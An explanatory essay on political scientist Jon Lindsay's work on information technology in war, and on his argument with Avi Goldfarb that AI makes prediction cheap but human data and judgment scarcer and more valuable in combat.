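# Jon Lindsay on why AI raises the importance of human judgment in war

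## How militaries use information: Lindsay's naval service and his 2020 book

Jon R. Lindsay is a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies how armed forces use information technology. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) raises the importance of human judgment in war. As machines make prediction easier, militaries depend more on good data and on people who can decide what is worth doing, both of which are hard to get in war.

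Lindsay came to that view through mapping programs, slide decks and drone video, which are less glamorous than AI. His curriculum vitae (Lindsay, 2026) lists a bachelor's in symbolic systems (1995) and a master's in computer science (1996), both from Stanford. He was an active-duty intelligence officer in the US Navy from 1996 to 2003 and a reservist from 2005 to 2014, and he received a doctorate in political science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011. He then held posts at San Diego and Toronto before moving to Georgia Tech in 2021. He drew much of his material from two wars. He served during the Kosovo campaign of 1999, and the Navy mobilised him for Iraq in 2007, while he was a doctoral student.

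### Friction, and the hope of removing it

Lindsay takes his starting terms from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. Clausewitz described a fog of uncertainty over most of what a commander has to act on, and friction, the small difficulties that accumulate and make real war differ from war on paper. *Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017) quotes his best-known line on friction: "Everything in war is very simple, but the simplest thing is difficult."

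The US Air Force colonel John Boyd later offered a model of how to get ahead of an opponent under these conditions. In his model, the OODA loop, each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster keeps presenting the other with situations it has not yet understood. Most of what Lindsay went on to study happens in the orienting step, when people make sense of what they have observed.

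In the 1990s many American officers expected computer networks to speed up this loop and clear away the fog of war, a change they called a revolution in military affairs. Admiral William Owens titled his book on it *Lifting the Fog of War* and imagined commanders who could see a battlefield as large as Iraq. MIT Technology Review published an early doubt in 2001, based on experience in offices and markets, where transparency often creates more conflict than it resolves. Lindsay calls the general hope the "technology theory of victory". In the Munk School's *In Conversation with Jon Lindsay*, he traces it back to 1909, when enthusiasts made similar promises about telegraphs and wireless.

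Lindsay objects that the tools for reducing uncertainty also create new uncertainty. Firing a missile from far away lowers the danger to the person aiming it, but the coordinates come from a global bureaucracy of sensors, databases and offices in which a great deal can go wrong. Lindsay borrows the term "data friction" from Paul Edwards, a historian of climate science, to describe the time, energy and attention that people spend just to collect, check, store and move data.

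### The theory: problems, solutions and fit

In *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020), Lindsay builds a theory around what he calls information practice, the everyday work people in a military organisation do to gather, interpret, repair and use information. The quality of that work depends on how well two things fit together.

In his 2020 book, Lindsay combines two factors to distinguish four kinds of information practice in militaries. The first is the problem outside the organisation. He calls it "constrained" when geography, technology or the enemy's habits keep it stable and easy to describe, and "unconstrained" when it is ambiguous or keeps changing. The second is how the organisation handles information. He calls this "institutionalized" when people share formal standards and procedures, and "organic" when they improvise from the bottom up.

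| Outside problem | Organisation's solution | Kind of practice | Effect on performance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Institutionalised | Managed | Improves it | RAF Fighter Command, 1940 |
| Unconstrained | Institutionalised | Insulated | Undermines it | Special operations in Anbar, 2007–08 |
| Unconstrained | Organic | Adaptive | Can improve it | User-built mission-planning software |
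| Constrained | Organic | Problematic | Undermines it | Bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 |

In insulated practice, staff follow procedures that no longer match the world, and those procedures screen out evidence of the mismatch. In problematic practice, the task calls for coordination, but people improvise separately. In 1999, for example, American planners faced a tightly constrained targeting problem but bombed an embassy by mistake because nobody had properly coordinated the information. Lindsay calls the trouble in both cases information friction, meaning that the symbols on the screen stop corresponding reliably to things outside.

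No combination lasts, because the enemy reacts. Grauer, Biddle and colleagues (2021) describe the cycle in *Roundtable XII-9*, a set of reviews with a reply from Lindsay. A force with managed practice is hard to beat directly, so its opponent starts behaving ambiguously. The force's routines go out of date and its practice becomes insulated. After some painful experiences, its personnel improvise, and practice becomes adaptive. The opponent then settles on the tactics that have worked best, which makes the problem regular again. Continued improvisation now does harm as often as good, so managers standardise. Lindsay adds that each turn of the cycle tends to make the information system more complicated.

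### Radar, maps and drones

For managed practice, Lindsay used the large archive on the Battle of Britain. The Royal Air Force was defending an island and had prepared for decades. It combined radar with signals intelligence and about 1,000 observation posts. The computer scientist Susan Landau highlights that figure in the reviews introduced by Grossman in *Book Review*. The Luftwaffe had the harder offensive task and a more dysfunctional bureaucracy. Lindsay had already compared this battle with Iraq in his doctoral thesis, *Information friction* (2011), to see whether ideas from his fieldwork held in a different setting. The older and much simpler British network produced less friction and better performance than the one in Iraq, which counts against the view that better equipment explains success. But information did not win the battle alone. Jacquelyn Schneider, another reviewer, stresses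 Lindsay's observation that many German raids got through and that the British still needed a mass of fighters.

The software case began as a separate study, *War Upon the Map* (Lindsay 2006), an early version of an article he published in 2010. It reconstructs the history of FalconView, a digital mapping program that Air National Guard F-16 pilots and programmers at Georgia Tech developed in the 1990s, from interviews, correspondence and official and unofficial documents. The official alternative at the time ran on machines that took four people to lift and a cargo plane to transport. Pilots knew what they needed from a planning tool, much of which would have been hard to write into a contract, and they could build and copy software on ordinary personal computers. FalconView cost about $20 million in all. The official programme meant to replace it was due to spend more than $1 billion in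 its first decade and had fielded no certified version by early 2006.

Lindsay does not conclude that soldiers should write all their own software. Users change jobs every couple of years, seldom document their work and can create security holes. Hackers from China stole FalconView in 2005, and Pentagon officials tightened control in response.

In the drone chapter, he follows one system through several turns of the cycle. Officers first armed the Predator drone to get around military bureaucracy, and loose coordination led to some tragic errors. The Obama administration added layers of approval to reduce the error rate. The Trump administration cut them back, and civilian casualties rose. Lindsay also draws on enemy sources, including an al-Qaeda commander's writings on how to deal with American drones.

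### The Anbar case, step by step

Lindsay based the Iraq chapter on what he saw himself. From 2007 to 2008 he served in the headquarters of a special operations task force in Anbar province, in western Iraq. He was the "nonlethal effects officer", responsible for relations with the local tribes. Over a six-month deployment he observed the staff work behind more than 200 raids and the capture of more than 300 people.

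In Lindsay's theory, the outside problem was unconstrained, because who counted as an enemy depended on local politics, which were changing. In 2006 a classified American report concluded that the coalition could no longer defeat the insurgency in Anbar militarily. A year and a half later, violence was at its lowest since the war began, largely because tribes that had fought the occupation had turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq.

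The task force's solution was institutionalised. Its official procedure had five steps: find a target, fix his location, "finish" him by capture or killing, exploit what the raid turned up, and analyse it. Navy SEALs dominated the unit, and their selection, training and self-image favoured raids over negotiation.

Lindsay found that poor data sped the raids up. Analysts rotated through every six months and few spoke Arabic. Reports had misspelled names or left out a man's tribe. People copied and altered files freely and lost track of where claims had come from. Staff had to fill these gaps, and they did so in the way that made sense to them, which usually meant producing another target. The main idea of *Target Practice* is that friction also gives people traction, which they can use to build a picture of the world that suits their own preferences.

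Nothing in the routine corrected the picture. Headquarters watched raids live on video but paid much less attention to whether the captive was the right man or had told interrogators anything useful. Staff rarely completed the last two steps of the procedure. US Marines nearby worked more like police, on foot among the population, and could check what they heard as they went.

Lindsay's account is good evidence of how a headquarters can stay busy without knowing what effect it is having, but weaker evidence that the raids were a mistake. He could not measure what they did to Anbar's politics, and he treats the unit's inability or unwillingness to find out as a finding in itself. Historians still disagree about why the province calmed down, and some credit special operations raids with crippling the insurgency across Iraq. Lindsay was also an interested party, since his job was to argue for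 the missions that the SEALs liked least, and he often lost.

### What the reviewers disputed

Derek Reveron of the US Naval War College questioned this case in the same roundtable as Grossman. The task force may have been doing its share while Marines and diplomats did theirs. If raiding was wrong for Anbar, he asked, why blame information practice rather than strategy? The Marines also have a strong combat culture, and they adapted. Lindsay's two variables describe that difference without explaining it. Reveron wanted a full chapter on conventional forces in the same place at the same time, which would have been a much better test.

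Stephen Biddle, a leading scholar of military effectiveness, found the Iraq chapter truer to the headquarters he had visited than any other account he had read. In the roundtable by Grauer and colleagues, he objected to the theory. He could not tell whether the cases were meant to test it or only to illustrate it. He also thought Lindsay had left out the question most readers would bring to the book, which is how much information practice matters for victory compared with numbers, firepower, morale or supply.

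Myriam Dunn Cavelty, of ETH Zürich, added that Lindsay had picked cases because they displayed the patterns he was describing, so none could easily have counted against his argument. Most cover a single pattern and so offer little evidence for the cycle he claims. She also questioned the distinction between an organisation and its environment, because a military that acts on its own picture of the enemy changes the enemy. Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism and technology, asked whether anyone still believed in the revolution in military affairs that Lindsay was attacking.

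In his reply, Lindsay agreed with Biddle that much work remained to clarify and test the links between technology, practice and performance, and said that ethnography is better suited to constructing theories than to testing them. He agreed with Dunn Cavelty that problems and solutions shape each other, and pointed to passages where he had said so. He told Cronin that the revolution was only the most exaggerated version of a recurring belief. He also raised an objection that the reviewers had missed. He had been an amateur developer of FalconView extensions, which might explain his warmth towards users who innovate, and his job in Iraq might explain his coolness towards the SEALs.

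Lindsay's answer on victory was that information practice is necessary for military performance but cannot explain it alone. Supply, training, strategy and morale all work through information, so he expects any kind of failure to show up as information friction. A force can still win with serious information problems if its enemy has worse luck. This position is sensible, but if every kind of failure produces friction, finding friction in a defeated army does little to explain its defeat. Lindsay is most confident in a narrower claim, that the more a military relies on information technology, the more its effectiveness depends on how people use it.

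Lindsay recommends "adaptive management", in which the institution supports technically skilled people close to operations and keeps their inventions secure and compatible. Schneider reads FalconView as support for both parts of this advice, since inventions from below need a budget and an office behind them to spread, and reforms from above fail without users. The advice has had something like a trial in a Navy Reserve programme that Reveron had helped set up. The programme drew on Lindsay's field reports and recruited and trained technically skilled people, but it took many years and never fully met its goals, partly because the skills needed in the combat zone kept changing.

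### What followed for automation

Clausewitz wrote that methods drilled into troops become part of the conduct of war. In *Target Practice*, Lindsay extends the point to software, where the algorithms in a guided weapon or an analyst's toolkit are drilled into the organisation in much the same way. On this view, an automated procedure is a highly institutionalised solution. It should work well on a stable problem, such as tracking bombers on their way to England, but it also gives the enemy a reason to make the problem less stable.

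Automation can also increase the need for people. Edwards, who called the book a masterpiece in the roundtable with Grauer and colleagues, notes that automating an old routine almost always creates new ones, along with urgent breakdowns that workers have to improvise to fix. Lindsay had observed in his thesis that militaries investing heavily in information technology also tend to build larger headquarters staffs and move a larger share of their personnel into knowledge work. People still did most of the interpreting in the cases behind this argument, so the book could not settle what would happen once software did more of it. But Lindsay told the Munk School, "The more sophisticated the technology gets, the more important the people get," and he and the economist Avi Goldfarb set out to explain why that should hold for AI.

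## Cheap prediction and scarce judgment: the argument with Avi Goldfarb, 2020–2022

Goldfarb is an economist at the University of Toronto, where Lindsay also taught at the time. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), a book for business readers, Goldfarb and two colleagues described recent AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Goldfarb and Lindsay applied that idea to armed forces in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), a short report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They developed it at full length in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in the journal *International Security*.

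### A decision in four parts

Lindsay and Goldfarb divide every decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Data are information about the world. Prediction means filling in missing information from available data, which includes forecasting but also recognising a face or translating a sentence. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, and therefore what to predict and how to act on the prediction. Action changes the world and produces new data. In the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), prediction corresponds to orienting and judgment to deciding. The division follows the economist Herbert Simon, who, as the 2022 article notes, wrote in 1959 that a real decision combines values, facts and inferences drawn from both.

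*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, an article in The National Interest, gives an everyday example. A machine can estimate the chance of rain from past weather, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

A military example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, gives a 90% chance that a vehicle is hostile. Suppose also that the harm of letting a hostile vehicle go is rated at 10, and the harm of hitting a civilian one at 50. Holding fire then has an expected harm of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and striking has an expected harm of 0.1 × 50 = 5, so striking is better. If the harm of hitting a civilian vehicle is rated at 100 instead, the same prediction gives striking an expected harm of 10, and holding fire is better. More imagery might change the 90% estimate,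 but it cannot determine whether hitting a civilian vehicle should be rated at 50 or 100.

### The argument, premise by premise

Goldfarb and Lindsay's first premise is that nearly every impressive achievement of AI up to 2020, from route planning to beating champions at Go, was an advance in prediction. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) extended this to programs that generate text, code and images, since they also work by statistical prediction.

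The second premise comes from economics. A substitute replaces a good, while a complement is used with it and becomes more valuable when the good gets cheaper. When bread gets cheaper, for example, people buy more butter. Cars replaced horse-drawn carts but increased demand for road builders and mechanics. If machines make prediction cheap, they may replace some of the people who make predictions, but data and judgment will become more valuable because a prediction is useless without them.

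The third premise is that good data and clear judgment, the two complements of prediction, are scarce in war. Information from combat is unreliable, and people disagree about what a war is for and what it is worth. (Lindsay later traced both problems to the lack of shared institutions between enemies.) Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armed forces that rely more on AI will depend more on people.

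Goldfarb and Lindsay also appeal to history. Industrial armies automated action with vehicles and long-range fire, and digital armies automated much of data collection. Each change moved human work to another part of the decision. Long-range missiles, for example, rely on a bureaucracy to supply their coordinates. The pattern is real, but it rests on two earlier rounds of automation, neither of which took over the interpretive work that people had moved into.

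The 2022 article argues that AI makes judgment more valuable, but it calls AI's overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate". Organisations will make more predictions but will not necessarily perform better. Judgment could also become more valuable without more people exercising it, for example if software applies a single general's decision ten thousand times.

### Which tasks suit machines

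Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to do well at some military tasks and badly at others. In 2020 they sorted tasks by how much good data exists and how clearly people can define what they want.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

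Commercial AI has succeeded in the top left of the grid. Georgia Tech's account of the 2022 article gives the example of the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks follow well-mapped routes and need little human help unless something blocks the road. In the military, supply and personnel offices come closest to these conditions, because peacetime bureaucracy has already standardised their work.

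Automation is riskiest where the goal is clear and the data are poor. A weapon with precise instructions and unreliable information may fire on civilians or friendly troops. Where data are plentiful but judgment is difficult, machines can help people handle large volumes of sensor reports, but people have to guide and check them, since a change in the mission can make existing data irrelevant. Where the data are poor and judgment is difficult, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to keep the advantage over machines.

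The grid usefully separates tasks that talk of "military AI" lumps together, but it is not always obvious where a task belongs. Targeting counts as a defined judgment only after somebody has decided whether to weight a civilian death at 50 or 100. If allies disagree on the number, the task moves down a row, even though the software and the target are the same.

Who makes the judgments depends on whether people can specify them beforehand. If they can, one decision at the top can govern many cases, which centralises authority. Otherwise, someone must decide afresh after each prediction, and authority spreads downwards. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine. Some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, so a doctor adds little once a machine has made the diagnosis. But treatment for diabetes or depression varies greatly with the patient, so the doctor still has to choose.

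Goldfarb and Lindsay expect war to look more like the second kind of medicine. In 1999, General Charles Krulak of the US Marines wrote of the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose small decisions can have large political effects. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI will extend the reach of such leaders, who will also need to be able to reprogram their systems when something unforeseen happens. They also see drawbacks. If more people have a say in each decision, more people can block it, and responsibility may be spread so widely that nobody holds it.

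### How an enemy would respond

Goldfarb and Lindsay then argue that if an army's strength depends on good data and clear judgment, its enemies have reason to attack both.

In the vehicle example, an enemy who starts using civilian trucks might lower the classifier's estimate from 90% to 80%. If the army gives a civilian death a weight of 50, the expected loss is now 8 from holding fire and 10 from striking, so it holds its fire. The enemy could also target the judgment instead of the prediction, for example by publicising civilian deaths until the army's government gives each one a weight of 100 rather than 50. Goldfarb and Lindsay list many such moves, including new tactics that the training data do not cover, corrupted data, disinformation and campaigns to change the rules on the use of force. They conclude that AI could make wars longer and less decisive, whereas many other writers expect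 it to make them faster.

Part of this has entered professional military thinking. *From Data to Victory*, an article in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, defines "analytic superiority" as an advantage in collecting data and in building and deploying models, while denying an adversary the ability to do the same. This confirms that soldiers see the incentive for such attacks, but it isn't evidence of how well they work or whether they lengthen wars.

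In the National Interest article, Goldfarb and Lindsay looked for early evidence in Ukraine. They found AI mostly in supporting roles, such as sorting intelligence, detecting malware and running the commercial logistics that carried aid. They argued that it was helping to prolong the war by strengthening Ukraine's resistance. They also attributed Russia's intelligence failures more to an insular leadership than to poor data or analysis. Their explanation of Russia's failures fits their theory better than their claim about the war's length does. AI may well lengthen a war by successfully helping a defender hold out, but their theory attributes delay to enemies spoiling the data and confusing the judgment.

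Deception is also much older than AI, as Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge. Their conclusion follows only if a force that depends on AI is easier to confuse than one that depends on human analysts. They give reasons to expect this but don't measure it. An army that has to disperse and keep changing its tactics to evade its enemy may also fight less well, which could shorten a war.

Joel Brenner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) later supported the argument about data. Brenner argues that the data AI needs to prevent strategic surprise will often be missing. Adversaries can use their own AI systems to supply false signals, and domestic legal limits and classification rules keep information from people who could use it. He adds that AI will not stop people from misreading or politicising intelligence, and that nobody should rely on it for judgment. But he also expects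 it to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting, which are both close to the tasks that the 2020 grid reserves for people or for teams of people and machines.

### What Goldfarb's own model implies

Goldfarb's earlier work is more cautious than the bread-and-butter comparison, which suggests that cheap prediction must always raise the value of judgment. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) built a mathematical model of how prediction and judgment interact.

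In the model, a person chooses between a safe action with a known payoff, *S*, and a risky action that yields either a higher payoff, *R*, or a lower one, *r*. Prediction reveals which of two possible states the world is in. Judgment reveals whether the risky action would yield *R* or *r* in a given state, but it takes time, which reduces the value of the eventual payoff.

Suppose there are two equally likely states. The safe action yields 100, and the risky one yields either 150 or 0, with even odds in each state. Suppose also, for now, that judgment is instant.

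| What the person has | Best policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Always play safe | 100 |
| Prediction only | Always play safe, since the payoffs remain unknown | 100 |
| Judgment only | Take the risk if it pays in both states (a 1 in 4 chance) | 112.5 |
| Both | Take the risk if it pays in the actual state (a 1 in 2 chance) | 125 |

Prediction and judgment make each other more valuable, as Goldfarb and Lindsay say. Having judgment raises the value of prediction from zero to 12.5, and having prediction raises the value of judgment from 12.5 to 25.

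The relationship changes with the speed of judgment. If less than 80% of the payoff remains after the time spent thinking, the person in this example does better to play safe at once, and prediction is worth nothing. As judgment gets quicker, the value of prediction rises to about 16, when roughly 93% of the payoff remains, and then falls to 12.5 as judgment gets quicker still, because someone who can quickly think through both possibilities has less need to know which one will occur. Agrawal and colleagues say in their summary that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult, but their proof also shows that the two become substitutes when judgment is easy enough.

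Judgment in war is seldom easy, so that upper limit barely weakens the military argument. The lower limit matters more, because if a staff cannot work out in time what the outcomes are worth, better prediction will not change what the staff does.

In a larger version of the model, with many possible states, the economists speculate that machines could handle the most common situations, because people already know the best response and can program it. Machines could also handle the rarest ones, where nobody can predict the state and the best available policy is a fixed default. People would apply judgment in the situations in between. Better prediction at first gives them more of these situations to judge, but it also makes it possible to study their choices and program those too. The effect on the value of judgment therefore depends heavily on whether better prediction leads to full automation.

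This is hard to reconcile with the bottom right of the military grid, where poor data and difficult judgment are supposed to favour people. On the economists' reasoning, some of those tasks might be quite easy to automate, since a machine can follow a default as well as an officer can. The best reply is that their model has only one decision-maker, a limit they point out, and a fixed default is much more dangerous against an enemy who can learn it.

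Better prediction can also make a disagreement about values irrelevant. If the classifier in the vehicle example becomes 99% certain, holding fire has an expected loss of 9.9. Striking has an expected loss of 0.5 for an officer who puts the loss from a civilian death at 50, and 1 for an officer who puts it at 100, so both would now strike. Whether the total demand for judgment rises then depends on how many new and less certain cases officers have to decide as prediction becomes easier.

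Another assumption of the model is that only people can exercise judgment. Agrawal and colleagues defended this in 2018 by arguing that AI could not infer what a person wants, except in rudimentary experiments in closed settings. That claim is about the technology of the time, and the military argument also relies on it.

### Judgment fixed in advance

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines can apply judgments that people have already made. In 2023, Lindsay said that full automation may be feasible if people can write the decision as "if X then Y" and have plenty of data for telling X from not-X. He disagrees with enthusiasts about how often war meets these conditions. He adds that people have to keep deciding what to predict, and when, even after a system has been designed and put into use.

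A critic could answer that developers' decisions are also human judgment, and that they may be enough. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) addresses this objection in discussing AI agents used in the steps from finding a target to attacking it. It accepts that people need not decide at every step, but argues that judgment exercised too far from the outcome no longer secures safety, responsibility or dignity, which were the reasons for requiring it. This is a good argument about what armies ought to do, but it does not show that an army that fixed its judgments in advance would lose.

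Keeping a person in the process may not preserve judgment either. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system", ideally leaving people more time for larger choices. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) describes how this can go wrong when a targeting system discards the alternatives and presents a single "best" target. The commander can then only approve or reject a choice the software has made, though the decision is formally the commander's. This is a serious problem for the human-machine teams in the 2020 grid, which work only if people can see enough to question the machine.

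### How wide is "judgment"?

In the economists' model, "judgment" means only working out payoffs. The Brookings report starts from the same definition but also gives people the job of noticing when data have stopped being relevant. That job looks a lot like prediction, because it means inferring from evidence that the situation has changed. By 2023 Lindsay was willing to let judgment cover "all manner of meaning, value, preference, or care".

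A wider definition of judgment makes the thesis harder to refute. If a machine learns to spot outdated data or draft a sound campaign plan, a defender of the thesis can always say that the real judgment lay elsewhere. Lindsay and Goldfarb have not been consistent about the limits of automation. In their National Interest article, they state flatly that strategy and leadership "cannot be automated". Speaking to Georgia Tech about the same research, Lindsay left open whether people would eventually automate judgment or some parts of it would resist automation.

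In *The More Dismal Science*, a response paper for an economics conference, Lindsay (2024) makes the strongest case for human judgment at the top of government. He writes that the hardest judgment in security policy is "deciding what is worth killing and dying for", and that AI cannot make it. Better prediction alone seems unlikely to settle that question. But very few people in any country make that decision, so it only weakly supports the claim that a whole military will need more human judgment.

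The claims about organisations are easier to check. Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted in 2020 that armed forces using AI would need better-educated personnel and more coordination between units, and that junior staff would make more of the difficult decisions. If such forces instead cut their headquarters and analysts, left junior staff with less to decide and fought at least as well, the thesis would be wrong about military organisations under any definition of judgment.

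## Why war resists automation, and what follows for autonomous weapons, 2019–2026

Goldfarb and Lindsay had argued that good data and clear judgment are scarce in war. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay explains why in terms of institutions, the shared rules, standards and organisations that let people cooperate. A ride-sharing company can automate routing and billing because other people have standardised maps and payments, courts enforce its contracts, and its managers broadly agree on what they want.

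War tends to break out where institutions are weak. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, meaning that no higher government can make states keep their word. Enemies hide, lie and change their methods, and people on the same side often disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay concludes that AI's commercial success may be a poor guide to its performance in combat.

Lindsay also sees a reason to doubt machine prediction in how wars begin. Fighting is so destructive that two governments that agreed on who would win, and with what losses, would usually do better to settle. When they fight anyway, at least one of them has probably misjudged something. This argument holds for the outcome of a whole war, but it has little bearing on smaller predictions, such as whether an object in a photograph is a tank.

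### An objection from 1985

Lindsay relies mainly on the computer scientist David Parnas for historical evidence. In 1985 Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative and published his reasons. The initiative was the Reagan administration's plan for an automated system to shoot down ballistic missiles.

Programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, and the Soviets could change both on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the war. Military software usually becomes reliable because people fix it while it is in use. The US Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and technicians in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Parnas did not think AI would help or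 expect 20 years of research to make the problem solvable.

The AI that Parnas knew followed human-written rules, while modern systems learn from examples. Lindsay argues that Parnas's objections still apply because they come from the nature of war and military organisations. He is right that learning from examples does not reveal what an enemy will do differently next time. But Parnas was judging a system that had to work the first time it was used, against an all-out nuclear attack. Israel's Iron Dome, which can intercept rockets automatically, faces smaller, repeated attacks, so its engineers can learn from each one.

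### Eight conditions for machine learning

Lindsay accepts that anarchy is never complete, because armies have doctrine and standard procedures, and geography and law constrain both sides. He therefore expects more institutionalised tasks to be easier to automate. Testing this claim requires a way to judge how institutionalised a task is before anyone automates it. Otherwise, every success would count as confirmation. The closest Lindsay comes to providing one is a list of eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017.

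| Condition | Lindsay's assessment for war |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs lead to well-defined outputs | Rarely true, since hundreds of factors interact |
| Large digital data sets exist or people can create them | Exercises supply data for some tactical situations, but each war has unique features |
| Feedback is clear, with definable goals and measures | Goals are vague, disputed and changing |
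| The task needs no long reasoning from background knowledge or common sense | Most command decisions need both |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision | Commanders demand reasons, and courts martial may examine them |
| Users tolerate error and do not need the best possible answer | Often true, but it depends on the mission |
| The pattern to learn does not change rapidly | Change is constant |
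| The task needs no special dexterity or mobility | War is physically demanding, and equipment keeps breaking down |

Lindsay's assessments of AI's ability to reason and explain its output are out of date. Language models now work through long arguments, draw on wide background knowledge and give reasons for their recommendations, although those reasons may not match how the model reached its answer.

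The condition about feedback has held up better. War has no equivalent of the score a program gets when learning a video game. War colleges teach officers to set clear goals and objective measures of success, but Lindsay says that in practice political goals stay ambiguous and armed forces measure their own performance instead.

Lindsay finds it ironic that many people expect AI to speed up war, since a faster-changing war would make AI weapons less reliable. This conflates the speed of fighting with the speed at which war changes. A missile defence system has only seconds to react, but the missiles it faces today may behave much like last year's, so fighting can be too fast for people and still predictable enough for machines. Lindsay's irony applies when an enemy changes its tactics or equipment, which usually takes longer.

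Lindsay thinks tolerance of error is the one condition for automation that war may meet. Bombs miss, civilians die, and most commanders accept some mistakes as part of fighting. They accept far fewer in a hostage rescue or in handling nuclear weapons, and deciding how many to accept requires judgment.

This concession weakens his case more than he admits. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven, an American system that finds possible targets in imagery, was about 60% accurate, against 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The Pentagon kept expanding the programme anyway. An army that tolerates errors can automate a task despite poor data, especially if other people suffer from the mistakes.

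### Offices, complexity and repression

Lindsay and Goldfarb had already identified logistics and administration as the best military uses for automation. Lindsay adds recruitment, medicine and intelligence analysis, which also have close civilian counterparts. He has kept to this view, saying in Georgia Tech's *Jon Lindsay on NPR's Short Wave Podcast* (2026) that decision support systems, which supply information and plans to people, are "where the real action is".

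He also expects military organisations to become more complex. An AI system needs data from other offices, agencies and allies, many of which classify their data. People have to negotiate access and adjust the system when circumstances change. Involving more people also leads to more disagreement about goals.

Lindsay's bleakest prediction concerns repression. A government that censors and watches its own population has plenty of data and few privacy rules to obey, and its leaders agree that they want to stay in power. Such a government meets the conditions for machine learning much better than an army in combat does. Lindsay warns that diplomats could agree on rules for robots in major battles and overlook the use of AI for repression. He presents these political predictions as speculation and does not test them.

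Lindsay also speculates that the trade and institutions behind commercial AI make major wars less attractive and push conflict towards subversion and espionage. In 2023 he described Ukraine as a possible exception. The American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026 is another possible exception.

### Winning and signalling

Even if AI makes armies better at fighting, the political effect depends on what a government wants from its weapons. Lindsay and the political scientist Erik Gartzke have studied this problem as cross-domain deterrence, which means using one kind of military power to discourage an attack of another kind, for example by threatening to answer a cyberattack with air strikes. They edited a book on the subject in 2019 and published *Elements of Deterrence* in 2024.

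In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay draws on this work to list four things states want: to win, to keep costs low, to gain influence and to avoid miscalculation. They cannot have all four to the same degree. A small garrison on an ally's border may be too weak to stop an invasion, but it makes a promise to defend the ally believable, because an invader would have to attack the garrison. A secret cyber weapon may work very well in war, but its owner cannot threaten to use it without giving the target a chance to fix the weakness it exploits.

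Lindsay uses a standard model of bargaining to show how AI could affect the risk of war. An example with invented numbers shows one effect. Two states dispute a territory, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The first state thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, while the second puts that chance at 50%. If war would cost each of them the equivalent of 10% of the territory, the first state will accept any share above 50% and the second will give up as much as 60%, so they can make a deal. If robots reduce the cost to 2% each, the first state will want at least 58% and the second will offer no more than 52%, so the same disagreement leads to war.

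Other effects work in the opposite direction. AI may let a state inflict more damage on its enemy, which leaves more room for a deal. It may also give states more to fight over, for example by making Taiwan's chip industry more valuable to the United States. Lindsay concludes that nobody can say in general whether AI makes war more or less likely.

Lindsay is more definite about resolve, meaning how much harm a side will accept to get its way. A government might use robots because they are effective or because it is afraid of losing soldiers, and its enemy cannot tell which. The enemy may therefore test the government's resolve in other ways, such as attacking civilians, spreading the war to places without robots or prolonging it. Lindsay infers that armies could win battles at little risk to their soldiers and still cause longer wars in which civilians suffer more.

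As evidence, he cites a 2022 study of Pakistan by Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh, which found that militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians. A simpler explanation is that militants cannot reach the drone crews and civilians are easier to attack than soldiers, so the militants might have changed targets without considering American resolve.

The theory has other difficulties. Lindsay acknowledges, citing the political scientist Amy Zegart, that threats might be more credible when a state can punish an enemy with little or no loss to itself, because it then has little reason to stop. He also accepts that wars with AI are unlikely to be free of losses. In Ukraine, both sides use drones in a war of attrition, and neither can doubt that the other is willing to suffer. Governments can also show resolve by spending money and accepting economic damage. Lindsay's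 inference is therefore most plausible when a rich state attacks a distant enemy and puts few of its own people at risk.

### The judgment of Achilles

If people become more important in war, the kind of judgment they bring matters. Lindsay took this up in "Sing, Goddess, of the Wrath of AI", his essay in *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025). The essay's title echoes the opening of the *Iliad*, Homer's poem about the Trojan War.

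Achilles, the best Greek fighter, leaves the battle because his commander has taken an enslaved woman from him, and the Greeks nearly lose. He returns after the Trojan prince Hector kills Achilles' closest friend, then executes unarmed Trojans and desecrates Hector's corpse. His strength is the same throughout, but his anger determines how he uses it.

Soldiers act partly out of pride, grief and revenge, and Lindsay expects AI to amplify these passions. He thinks that enthusiasts and critics of military AI both overlook this. Enthusiasts assume that people will give machines clear instructions, and critics worry that machines will not follow the rules. Lindsay thinks the true horrors of AI in battle come less from misaligned machines than from the people who use them.

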